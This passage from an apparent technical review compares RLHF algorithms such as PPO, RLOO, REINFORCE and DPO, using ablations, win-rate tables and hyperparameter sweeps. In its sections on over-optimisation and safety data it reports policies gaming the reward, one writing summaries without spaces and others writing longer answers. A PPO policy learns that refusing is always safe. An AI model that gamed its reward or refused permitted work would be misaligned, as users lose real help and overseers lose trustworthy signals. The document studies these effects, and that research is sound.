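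Next, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, they turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic. PPO had been clipping less than 5% of the loss on average in all three pairings. They then removed the probability ratio $\rho_t$ as well. Neither change hurt the reward, and removing clipping may have raised it slightly. They call the resulting algorithm vanilla policy gradient. It still has a critic, but uses it only as a baseline.

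The low clipping rate depends partly on the training schedule. With two gradient steps per batch, clipping can act only on the second, apart from the effect of rounding errors. Reusing each batch more often or taking larger steps lets the policy move further from the one that generated the data, so more of the data could be clipped. Some evidence suggests that this matters little in practice. When Hugging Face increased the number of gradient steps per batch in its own version of RLOO, the share of clipped data barely changed, and the engineers concluded that rounding was causing the clipping.

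The last step was to stop treating each token as an action, which left REINFORCE with its moving-average baseline. It did about as well as vanilla policy gradient on all three pairings. Both methods have the same average gradient and differ only in noise, as the algebra for single-action training predicts, so the experiment compares their baselines. The trained critic was no better than the running average in this test.

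### How concentrated the policy was

The team also checked the argument's premise, that a fine-tuned language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. They used the Llama SFT model for HH, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a reply, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

That is very concentrated compared with a random policy, but it reduces the softmax noise only modestly, by between a third and two thirds. The formula for this noise is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum of squares lies between the square of the top probability and the top probability itself. An average top probability of 0.6 therefore puts the average noise between 0.40 and 0.64, compared with almost 1 for an even spread.

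Pretraining may reduce noise in other ways, for example by making the rewards for different completions more alike. But Ahmadian and colleagues didn't measure the variance of the gradients, so the experiment with $\lambda$ is the better evidence that PPO's protection against noise wasn't worth its drawbacks.

### Where the gains in win rate came from

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's completion to the dataset's. The last column gives the average length of the Llama models' replies.

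| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per reply (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RAFT, 4 completions | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RLOO, 2 completions | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 2 completions | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
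| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO with four completions beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The methods in between make it possible to split that lead into steps:

| Change | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to vanilla policy gradient (no bootstrapping or clipping) | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE (no critic) | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
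| REINFORCE to RLOO (four completions per prompt) | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| Total | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

Both the February 2024 preprint and the final version, published at the ACL conference that August, summarise the first row as a gain of "3.2% to 20.3%", but the win rates in both give a gain of 2.8 to 20.3 percentage points.

Removing the critic is the step that saves memory, and it changed the win rate very little. If GPT-4 judged 1,000 completions per method, as many as the reward model scored, chance could easily produce a gap of about 4 points between two equally good models. All three differences in the second row are smaller than that, and the team gives only one result per method, with no range across repeated runs. The critic therefore appears to have made no detectable difference once PPO had stopped bootstrapping from it. That is still a strong argument for leaving it out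 when memory is short.

On TL;DR, most of RLOO's lead over PPO came from the last step, the move from REINFORCE to RLOO. RLOO generated four completions per prompt, so it learned from about 1.2 million completions over the run, compared with about 300,000 for methods that generate one. Its advantage over REINFORCE therefore combines the effects of a better baseline and four times as much data, and the experiment can't separate them. The comparison between REINFORCE and PPO is fairer because both generated one completion per prompt. REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

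The results against DPO are less consistent. RLOO with four completions beat DPO by 11.3 points on TL;DR, but by only 4.7 and 2.2 on the two HH pairings, and the 2.2-point gap could be chance. REINFORCE lost to DPO on both HH pairings. The evidence that online methods beat DPO therefore comes mainly from RLOO and the summarisation task.

### Reward noise and stronger KL penalties

RAFT came closest to RLOO, but its win rate was lower in all three pairings when both used the same number of completions per prompt. RLOO led by an average of 5.3 points with two completions and 2.4 with four. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this gap to the completions that RAFT discards, and they ran two tests to look for other drawbacks of discarding them.

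In one test they added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. RLOO and RAFT both got worse, but RAFT's reward fell much further at the two higher levels. This is because RAFT trains on the completion that scores highest, and noise can make that the wrong one. Suppose one completion scores 1 point higher than another before independent noise is added to each score. The worse completion will end up with the higher score 24% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and 44% of the time if it is 5. RLOO also makes bad updates when this happens, but the noise averages to zero, so over many prompts its gradient still points in the right direction.

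The test shows that RLOO tolerates random errors in the scores, such as those caused by inconsistent labelling, but it doesn't cover the systematic errors that real reward models make. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, for example, the error doesn't average out, and RLOO will learn to write long answers.

The other test trained Pythia on HH with the KL penalty $\beta$ set to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, RLOO and RAFT ended up equally far from the reference model, and RLOO had the higher reward. At the larger values, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model, even though a stronger penalty is meant to keep the model closer to it.

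According to the team, this happens because the penalty changes which completion ranks first. Suppose two completions score 1.0 and 0.2, and their log-ratios to the reference model are 2 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first completion ranks first. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are 0.0 and 0.2, so the second does. RAFT then trains on the second completion at full strength, despite the small margin. RLOO gives the two completions weights of −0.2 and 0.2, so the near-tie produces only a small update.

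RLOO looks easier to tune than RAFT in these tests, at least for $\beta$. Neither test included PPO, so they don't show whether RLOO is easier to tune than PPO. The team relies on Engstrom and colleagues (2020) for PPO's reputation as a difficult algorithm, but they studied PPO and TRPO before RLHF on language models became common. A proper test would vary the same settings for PPO and RLOO and compare how much their results change.

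### How good the PPO baseline was

The case against PPO depends on whether the team trained it well. They tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO, and those two plus $2\times10^{-5}$ for RLOO and RAFT. The extra value didn't put PPO at a disadvantage, because the team ended up using $10^{-6}$ for every method.

The bigger problem is that the best learning rate, $10^{-6}$, was also the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, a larger replication with a smaller model, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) found that PPO did best at $10^{-7}$ on two of three tasks. The other algorithms might also have improved at a lower learning rate, so PPO's true deficit could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

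PPO also has settings that the simpler methods lack, and the paper's training details don't list their values for the PPO in the table. Its $\lambda$ was presumably below 1, because PPO and vanilla policy gradient differ only in $\lambda$ and clipping, and clipping had too little effect at $\lambda = 1$ to explain the 20-point gap between them on Llama. If so, the table doesn't show PPO at $\lambda = 1$, the value that the team's own experiment found best, and a developer could probably have recovered most of the 20 points by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

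The critic may also have had too little time to learn. It received roughly 200 updates in the Llama run (about 100 steps, with two gradient steps per batch), compared with about 790 in the Pythia run on HH and 1,200 in the Pythia run on TL;DR. PPO trailed vanilla policy gradient by 20.3 points in the shortest run, 7.2 in the middle one and 2.8 in the longest. This pattern is consistent with a critic that starts out inaccurate and slowly improves, but three runs with different models, data and batch sizes can't establish a trend.

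These doubts weaken the argument against PPO's performance more than the argument that PPO is harder to tune than REINFORCE, which has no $\lambda$ to set and no critic to train.

### One-sentence answers

The Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging 16.5 tokens, about a quarter as long as those of the model trained with RLOO. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model's whole answer was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model wrote much the same sentence, then explained the cause and advised stretching gradually.

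GPT-4 had to choose the more helpful reply, and a single sentence will usually lose. In the Llama results, ranking the seven online methods by reply length gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, except that RLOO and RAFT with four completions swap places. DPO doesn't fit this pattern, with replies of 104 tokens and a win rate slightly below RLOO's.

Length may not fully explain the judge's preferences. The explanation in RLOO's answer is useful, and an algorithm that learns more from the reward model may learn to explain more. PPO also scored lowest on the reward it was trained to maximise, although the reward model may itself give longer replies higher scores. Separating quality from length would have required comparing replies of similar length.

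Such short replies suggest that something went wrong in the PPO run. The PPO model was also worse at predicting the replies people preferred, with a perplexity of 40.4, compared with 27.6 for RLOO (lower is better). Vanilla policy gradient scored nearly as badly, at 39.0, even though its replies were more than twice as long. One possible cause of short replies is an optional step called reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues found that it made their PPO models write shorter summaries and win less often. *Back to Basics* doesn't specify in its training details whether the PPO run used it.

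The table doesn't include results for the SFT model, so we can't tell whether PPO's 32.0% on Llama was a small improvement over the starting model or a decline.

### Over-optimisation and human judges

For each method, the team reported the win rate of the checkpoint with the highest test reward. This is risky because a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained 1-billion-parameter models with PPO. Two runs earned higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, by writing summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

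Ahmadian and colleagues saw nothing so dramatic in their experiments, where win rates mostly rose with rewards. The exception was Pythia on HH, where RLOO won 47.6% of comparisons with two completions per prompt but only 43.7% with four. That could be mild over-optimisation or chance. The team says it did not study over-optimisation, which matters for this comparison because an algorithm that is better at raising the reward can also over-optimise sooner.

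People didn't judge any of the results. The preprint lists this as a limitation, saying that the team had not measured how well its simulated evaluation agreed with human preferences. The final version drops that sentence but adds no human ratings. On HH, the team asked GPT-4 only which reply was more helpful, although the dataset was also meant to teach models to avoid harm. A brief reply that lost on helpfulness might have done better on harmlessness.

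### A stronger PPO on the same summaries

RLOO's results have held up well outside the original team. Hugging Face, with some help from Ahmadian, used RLOO to train a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR with two completions per prompt. Its summaries beat the human-written ones 78.7% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, slightly above the best result in the original paper.

But PPO can do much better than 67.6% on this task. Huang and colleagues used it to train a Pythia model of the same size, and their best version won nearly 80% of comparisons with the human-written summaries. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and the learning rate to $3\times10^{-6}$, which falls between the two values that Ahmadian and colleagues tried. They also made four passes over each batch and started the critic as a copy of the reward model, so that it could already score summaries when training began.

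The two results of almost 80% don't show which algorithm is better, because GPT-3.5 judged the PPO model and GPT-4 judged the RLOO model. The setups were otherwise fairly similar, since Hugging Face started from Huang and colleagues' SFT and reward models. Hugging Face's engineers describe RLOO only as competitive with PPO.

The amount of training data may explain part of the change. Huang and colleagues trained PPO on a million completions, about three times as many as PPO received in the original comparison and close to the 1.2 million that RLOO received there with four completions per prompt. On summarisation, the evidence supports the weaker claim that RLOO can match a good PPO run without a critic. RLOO's 10-point lead in the original experiment was probably due in large part to how the team trained PPO.

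## Comparisons of PPO and DPO on the same data

PPO did worse than DPO on both dialogue tests in *Back to Basics*. Two other teams compared the algorithms in 2024 and found PPO ahead. Later experiments suggest that these teams were right about DPO's weakness, but that much of it comes from training on a fixed dataset, which PPO and other algorithms avoid.

### A policy that DPO's loss allows

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was really better than PPO or whether PPO could perform better than researchers had managed. They asked because ChatGPT and Claude were trained using reinforcement learning with a reward model, yet DPO models often had the best results on academic benchmarks.

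Their example of DPO's flaw has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which a person preferred A to B. If the policy's probabilities for A and B are $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

This is zero whenever $b=0$, however small $a$ is. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite. Instead, PPO learns to write A every time.

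More generally, a theorem shows that any policy PPO finds by optimising a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise DPO's loss.

The example shows an outcome the loss permits, but training may never reach it. Suppose the policy stores one logit per response, and C starts with a probability of 1% instead of zero. DPO's gradient raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. After A's logit rises by 1 and B's falls by 1, C's probability has fallen to about 0.65%.

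In real networks, a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some unseen responses too, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

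### Three additions to PPO

Xu and colleagues then looked for what PPO needed to work well. They started with batches of 64 completions and added three techniques in turn:

- Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each one and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates steady.
- Larger batches (512 completions in their default setup) make each gradient estimate less noisy.
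- A moving reference model follows the policy as a slow running average. The KL penalty then measures the distance from a recent version of the policy instead of from the SFT model.

They tested the additions on dialogue (the HH dataset) and on two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests, where the reward comes from running each program against tests. The coding columns give the percentage of problems for which at least one of five attempts passed on APPS, and at least one of 1,000 on CodeContests.

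| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 0.532 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 0.718 |

The rise from 18.0% to 44.4% on introductory problems overstates the benefit of PPO, because it is measured from basic PPO, which had cut the 34-billion-parameter SFT model's success rate by about half, from 38.6%. Normalisation only restored it to about that level, and the full recipe finished 5.8 points above the SFT model. The relative gain was larger on competition problems, where the success rate more than doubled.

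On dialogue, basic PPO achieved most of the gain. A developer training a chat model might never have noticed that anything was wrong, but one who tried the same code on programming problems would have concluded that PPO doesn't work. The table is therefore evidence that PPO can perform well, but also that it is easy to get wrong.

### Dialogue, safety and code

For dialogue, the team trained Llama-2-7B on HH with both PPO and DPO. GPT-4 compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts twice, swapping their order the second time, and the team counted a tie if the verdicts disagreed. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents this result as evidence that DPO can do worse than PPO.

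The GPT-4 result is weak evidence on its own, because a gap of 12 or more in 72 decided comparisons would occur by chance about one time in five if the models were equally good. Human raters gave a similar result, preferring PPO by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, though they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

Iterative DPO came closer to PPO. In this version, the policy generates new completions, a reward model picks the better ones, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, gave DPO's replies an average score of 0.611, iterative DPO's 0.678 and PPO's 0.718, so iteration closed more than 60% of the gap.

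The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe. If both responses in a pair were safe, the team preferred the more helpful one. Otherwise, they preferred the safer one. They also tried discarding the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model the dataset's creators released.

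| Comparisons used | Safe responses, DPO | Safe responses, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | 99.5% | −1.62 | 1.69 |
| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 92.6% | 2.46 | 5.88 |
| Also without safe–safe pairs | 95.8% | 94.9% | −2.86 | −8.04 |

Xu and colleagues' main results compare DPO in the bottom row with PPO in the top row, so the two algorithms were trained on different data. On the same data, PPO does much better in the first two rows, and DPO does better in the third. With only safe–unsafe pairs left, the reward model learned nothing about helpfulness, and PPO's policy learned that refusing to answer is always safe. PPO benefits from a good reward model but also exploits the gaps in one trained on narrow data.

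DPO was far more sensitive to its starting point than PPO. It reached the 71.8% safety rate in the top row only after an extra round of supervised fine-tuning on safe responses. Without that round, DPO reached 55.4% and PPO reached 99.5%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the safety rate to 99.9%, but helpfulness was still −2.96.

The largest gaps were in code. On CodeContests, each 34-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 programs per problem and used the public tests to select ten to submit. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced meaningless code fragments.

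DPO's score of zero looks more like a collapsed run than a fair measure of the algorithm. The team fixed DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ and varied only the batch size. They also gave PPO much more to learn from, since it made 16 passes through the problems and received a test result for every new program it generated, while DPO made one pass through pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

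PPO's advantage on APPS also depended on model size. On introductory problems, it beat the SFT model by 5.8 points at 34 billion parameters and by 2.7 at 13 billion, but at 7 billion it did slightly worse, solving 29.4% compared with the SFT model's 30.0%. Iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model at all three sizes. In 2024 this suggested that DPO couldn't learn from automatic checks even when trained on the model's own completions, but later work overturned that conclusion.

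### A smaller gap on eleven benchmarks

In a broader comparison, Ivison and colleagues used both PPO and DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used. They then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering six kinds of skill.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding, PPO minus DPO | Safety, PPO minus DPO | Truthfulness, PPO minus DPO |
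|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

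PPO's coding gain is the most consistent, appearing on every dataset. About half of it comes from DPO making the model worse. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding, while DPO models averaged 43.5 and PPO models averaged 46.4. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often preferred toxic answers and DPO learned that preference more strongly than PPO did. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms' safety scores were within a point of each other.

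PPO models were also much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no examples of this. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step work may explain the gain in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 training datasets. Choosing UltraFeedback's preferred completions by averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of using one overall rating, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as switching to PPO did. The quality of the completions made little difference. Training on subsets of UltraFeedback built from the answers of strong, middling and weak models gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

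Better reward models helped PPO less than the team expected. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of a 5-point gain on school mathematics. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more data did much better on RewardBench (79.8 against 61.0), which tests how well reward models pick the preferred completion. But the policy trained with it scored slightly lower.

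With Llama 3 8B as the base, PPO again outperformed DPO, 64.9 to 64.1. These gains are real but small relative to how much cheaper DPO is, and a developer with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on data than on PPO.

### Fresh completions, the reward model or the loss

PPO's lead could come from training on fresh completions, its separate reward model or its loss, and comparing the two algorithms directly can't show which of these matters.

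*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training with the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two completions' log-ratios towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In the online version, the policy generated new pairs, and a preference model trained on the same comparisons labelled which completion was better. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human judges, labelled the original data and evaluated the results.

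On all four datasets, the online version generally had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best win rate was also higher. The offline version had the advantage of a sweep over learning rates, $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online version used one setting throughout.

The team then tried to close the gap by saving everything the online policy had written, shuffling it and training an offline policy on it. The offline policy got the same completions and labels, but this helped much only on Chatbot Arena data. The same data in its original order would have reproduced the online run, so each completion needs to arrive while the policy is still likely to write it, although a little shuffling did no harm.

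Training the offline policy on better answers didn't solve the problem either. When the training pairs came from the finished online policy, the offline policy improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one completion from the SFT model worked better, because the policy starts training as the SFT model. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly but didn't close it.

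Most of these experiments used models of only 770 million parameters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of fresh completions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used DPO throughout and changed only how often the model writing the completions received the policy's latest weights. Offline DPO used completions from the starting model. A reward model or an answer checker labelled the completions in every version, so the source of the labels stayed the same.

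The Math500 column shows accuracy on a set of mathematics problems for models trained on mathematics. The other columns show how GPT-4o judged models trained on chat prompts. AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate corrected for length, and Arena-Hard tests difficult user requests.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
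| DPO, weights updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on mathematics and by 12 to 23 on chat. Updating the weights every ten steps kept most of the gain on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2, but only about 40% of it on Arena-Hard. Updating every five steps gave an Arena-Hard score of 49.8, almost level with online DPO. These results partly agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly stale data does no harm. On mathematics, DPO did as well as GRPO when given fresh completions and automatic checks, contrary to what the 2024 coding experiments suggested.

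Using a separate reward model seems to have its own benefit. Swamy and colleagues had found that a separate reward model predicts preferences better than a DPO policy does. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, confirmed this on HH with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They then asked whether DPO could use such a reward model without generating new text.

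DP3O trains a preference model on the existing comparisons and uses the model's estimated probabilities as labels for DPO. Suppose the preference model estimates that people would choose one completion over another 69% of the time. Ordinary DPO treats that preference as certain, so it can keep widening the gap between the policy's implied rewards for the two completions indefinitely. With a label of 0.69, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.8, and a wider gap increases the loss. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

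Tang and colleagues also found that a policy's accuracy at picking the preferred completion is a poor predictor of how well it writes. This seems compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because Tang's team measured the accuracy of the policy being trained, while Zhang and colleagues improved the labels the policy learns from. Their iterative DPO also had only three rounds, so it is easier to match than a method that refreshes its data every few steps. Current evidence suggests that both fresh completions and a separate reward model help, but nobody has worked out how much of PPO's lead each explains.

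Changing DPO's loss has improved results much less. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. Yang and colleagues report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 25.2% for their modified loss and 24.6% for DPO, although the gap on Arena-Hard was larger, at 3.7 points.

Online training alone doesn't guarantee better results than DPO, however. In Li's experiments, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but was 1.5 points behind at 0.5 billion, where another online variant scored almost zero. The advantage also disappeared on harder mathematics problems, where all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li attributes the differences on the easier problems largely to how well the models followed the required answer format.

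### Harms that a win rate can hide

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, in both online and offline training. The offline policy kept getting better at telling preferred from rejected answers in the recorded pairs, but that didn't reliably improve the answers it generated. A developer can't detect this decline from the training loss, and so has to test new completions to find out when to stop.

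A related problem is that DPO can make the preferred completion less likely, since its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected completions. Suppose the policy starts by giving each a probability of 20%, like the reference model, and training lowers the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The ratio has risen from 1 to 10, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.58. But the total probability of all other completions has risen from 60% to 89%, and the comparison contains no information about their quality.

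*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to completions about as good as the preferred one, such as those with the same meaning, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can happen even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the likelihood of both preferred and rejected completions also drops on test data.

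Tang and colleagues saw preferred completions become less likely in all their runs, with the largest drop in the offline ones. Their offline policies still improved on the SFT model for a while, so displacement isn't always harmful. The nonsense code from Xu and colleagues' DPO model is consistent with catastrophic displacement, but they didn't report which outputs had become more likely.

DPO's replies were much longer than RLOO's in *Back to Basics*, but online methods can have the same problem. Lanchantin and colleagues found that their online chat models wrote longer and longer answers because the reward model scored longer answers higher. They therefore used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to keep. On mathematics, answers sometimes suddenly became very short and less accurate instead.

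A model's chat score can also improve while its other abilities get worse. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama on chat prompts alone with online DPO, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a PPO model for three passes instead of one. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its accuracy on school mathematics peaked after one pass and its ability to follow precise instructions after half a pass.

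### How much credit PPO's extra parts deserve

Supporters of simpler algorithms can accept nearly all of this. Offline DPO has weaknesses, but REINFORCE and RLOO, like PPO, train on fresh completions scored by a reward model. The two 2024 studies compared PPO with DPO, and neither team trained a version of PPO without its critic.

The PPO that did well in these studies was also simpler than the full algorithm. Xu and colleagues turned off bootstrapping by setting $\lambda$ to 1, which was also the best setting in *Back to Basics*. None of the three additions Xu and colleagues made needs a critic, so a developer could use all of them with RLOO. Ivison and colleagues did bootstrap, with $\lambda=0.95$, but took only one gradient step on each batch, so clipping had almost no effect. They expected their findings to apply to REINFORCE too.

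In one of their tests, they generated completions for 512 prompts at a time, and training became unstable because the critic learned too slowly to give reliable advantages. They had to recalculate the critic's predictions before each small update.

Lanchantin and colleagues' results also fit the case for simplicity. Their version of GRPO has no clipping and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes it the same as RLOO except for a constant scaling factor. This version beat offline DPO by a wide margin. They didn't test PPO, though, so a well-tuned PPO might have done better.

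Direct comparisons of PPO, DPO and GRPO are less informative than they could be. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores across eight kinds of task. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94, DPO 4.70 and GRPO 4.69. On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO scored 6.45, GRPO 6.36 and PPO 6.23. But before preference training, the two models scored 4.84 and 6.33. Training barely changed their scores, so a test like this could easily miss a real difference between the algorithms.

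Some evidence suggests that limiting each update helps. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with DPPO, which replaces PPO-style clipping with a different limit on how far the policy can move. With a learned reward model, DPPO raised the reward faster and further on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. This is evidence against the clipping rule that PPO and GRPO use, but the comparison included no version without a limit, so it doesn't show whether developers could drop clipping altogether.

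The 2024 studies count more against the claim that DPO performs as well as PPO for much less work. Online DPO recovers much of the lost performance, but it again requires generating text during training and using a model or automatic check to judge it. With a reward model, online DPO needs about as much memory as RLOO, which is still far less than PPO needs. A developer who updates the generating model only every few steps can also generate and score many completions in parallel.

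## How much tuning each algorithm needs, from hyperparameter sweeps

Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO made their model worse at programming, but with three additions, PPO improved it. Developers who switch to a simpler algorithm hope to avoid that kind of failure. They need a sweep, rather than a count of the algorithm's settings, to find out whether they will. In a sweep, a team trains the same model many times with different settings.

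### How to measure sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the part of an algorithm's score that depends on retuning it for each task. A researcher tries many settings on several tasks and rescales the scores so that the tasks are comparable. The sensitivity is then

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_{h}S(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}S(e,h)$$

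where $E$ is the set of tasks and $S(e,h)$ is the rescaled score on task $e$ with settings $h$. The first term is the average score when the researcher picks the best settings for each task separately. The second is the best average that any single choice of settings achieves.

Suppose one choice of settings scores 0.9 on summarisation and 0.3 on dialogue, another scores 0.4 and 0.8, and a third scores 0.7 on both. Tuning separately for each task gives an average score of 0.85. The best single choice for both tasks is the third, which averages 0.70. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.15.

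Their other measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings that a developer must retune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. An algorithm with 12 settings has an effective dimensionality of two if ten of them can keep the same values for every task. A developer with only one task can use a simpler measure, the best score found minus the score with default settings or settings borrowed from another model.

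How much tuning an algorithm appears to need depends on the range of values in the sweep, because almost any hyperparameter seems to matter little when researchers change it by only 10%.

These measures also compare an algorithm with its own best result, so an algorithm that does equally badly at every setting counts as insensitive. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare it with the best possible policy instead. Because the KL-penalised objective has the exact solution that DPO builds on, a researcher can sample completions from the starting model, score them and estimate the reward that the best policy would earn. For example, if four equally likely completions score 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\beta=0.5$, the best policy earns an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the starting model.

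The Apple team found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of this limit on safety and summarisation tasks. Generating several completions and keeping the best one came close, but the model has to generate all of them every time someone uses it. Even the best setting in a sweep can therefore produce a policy that is far from the best possible one.

Adkins and colleagues applied their measures to PPO on five simulated robots. They tried 625 combinations of four settings (the learning rates of the policy and critic, $\lambda$, and a bonus for randomness), with 200 runs of each on every robot. They also tested six variants of PPO, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. The one that Xu and colleagues added to PPO raised performance more than it raised sensitivity.

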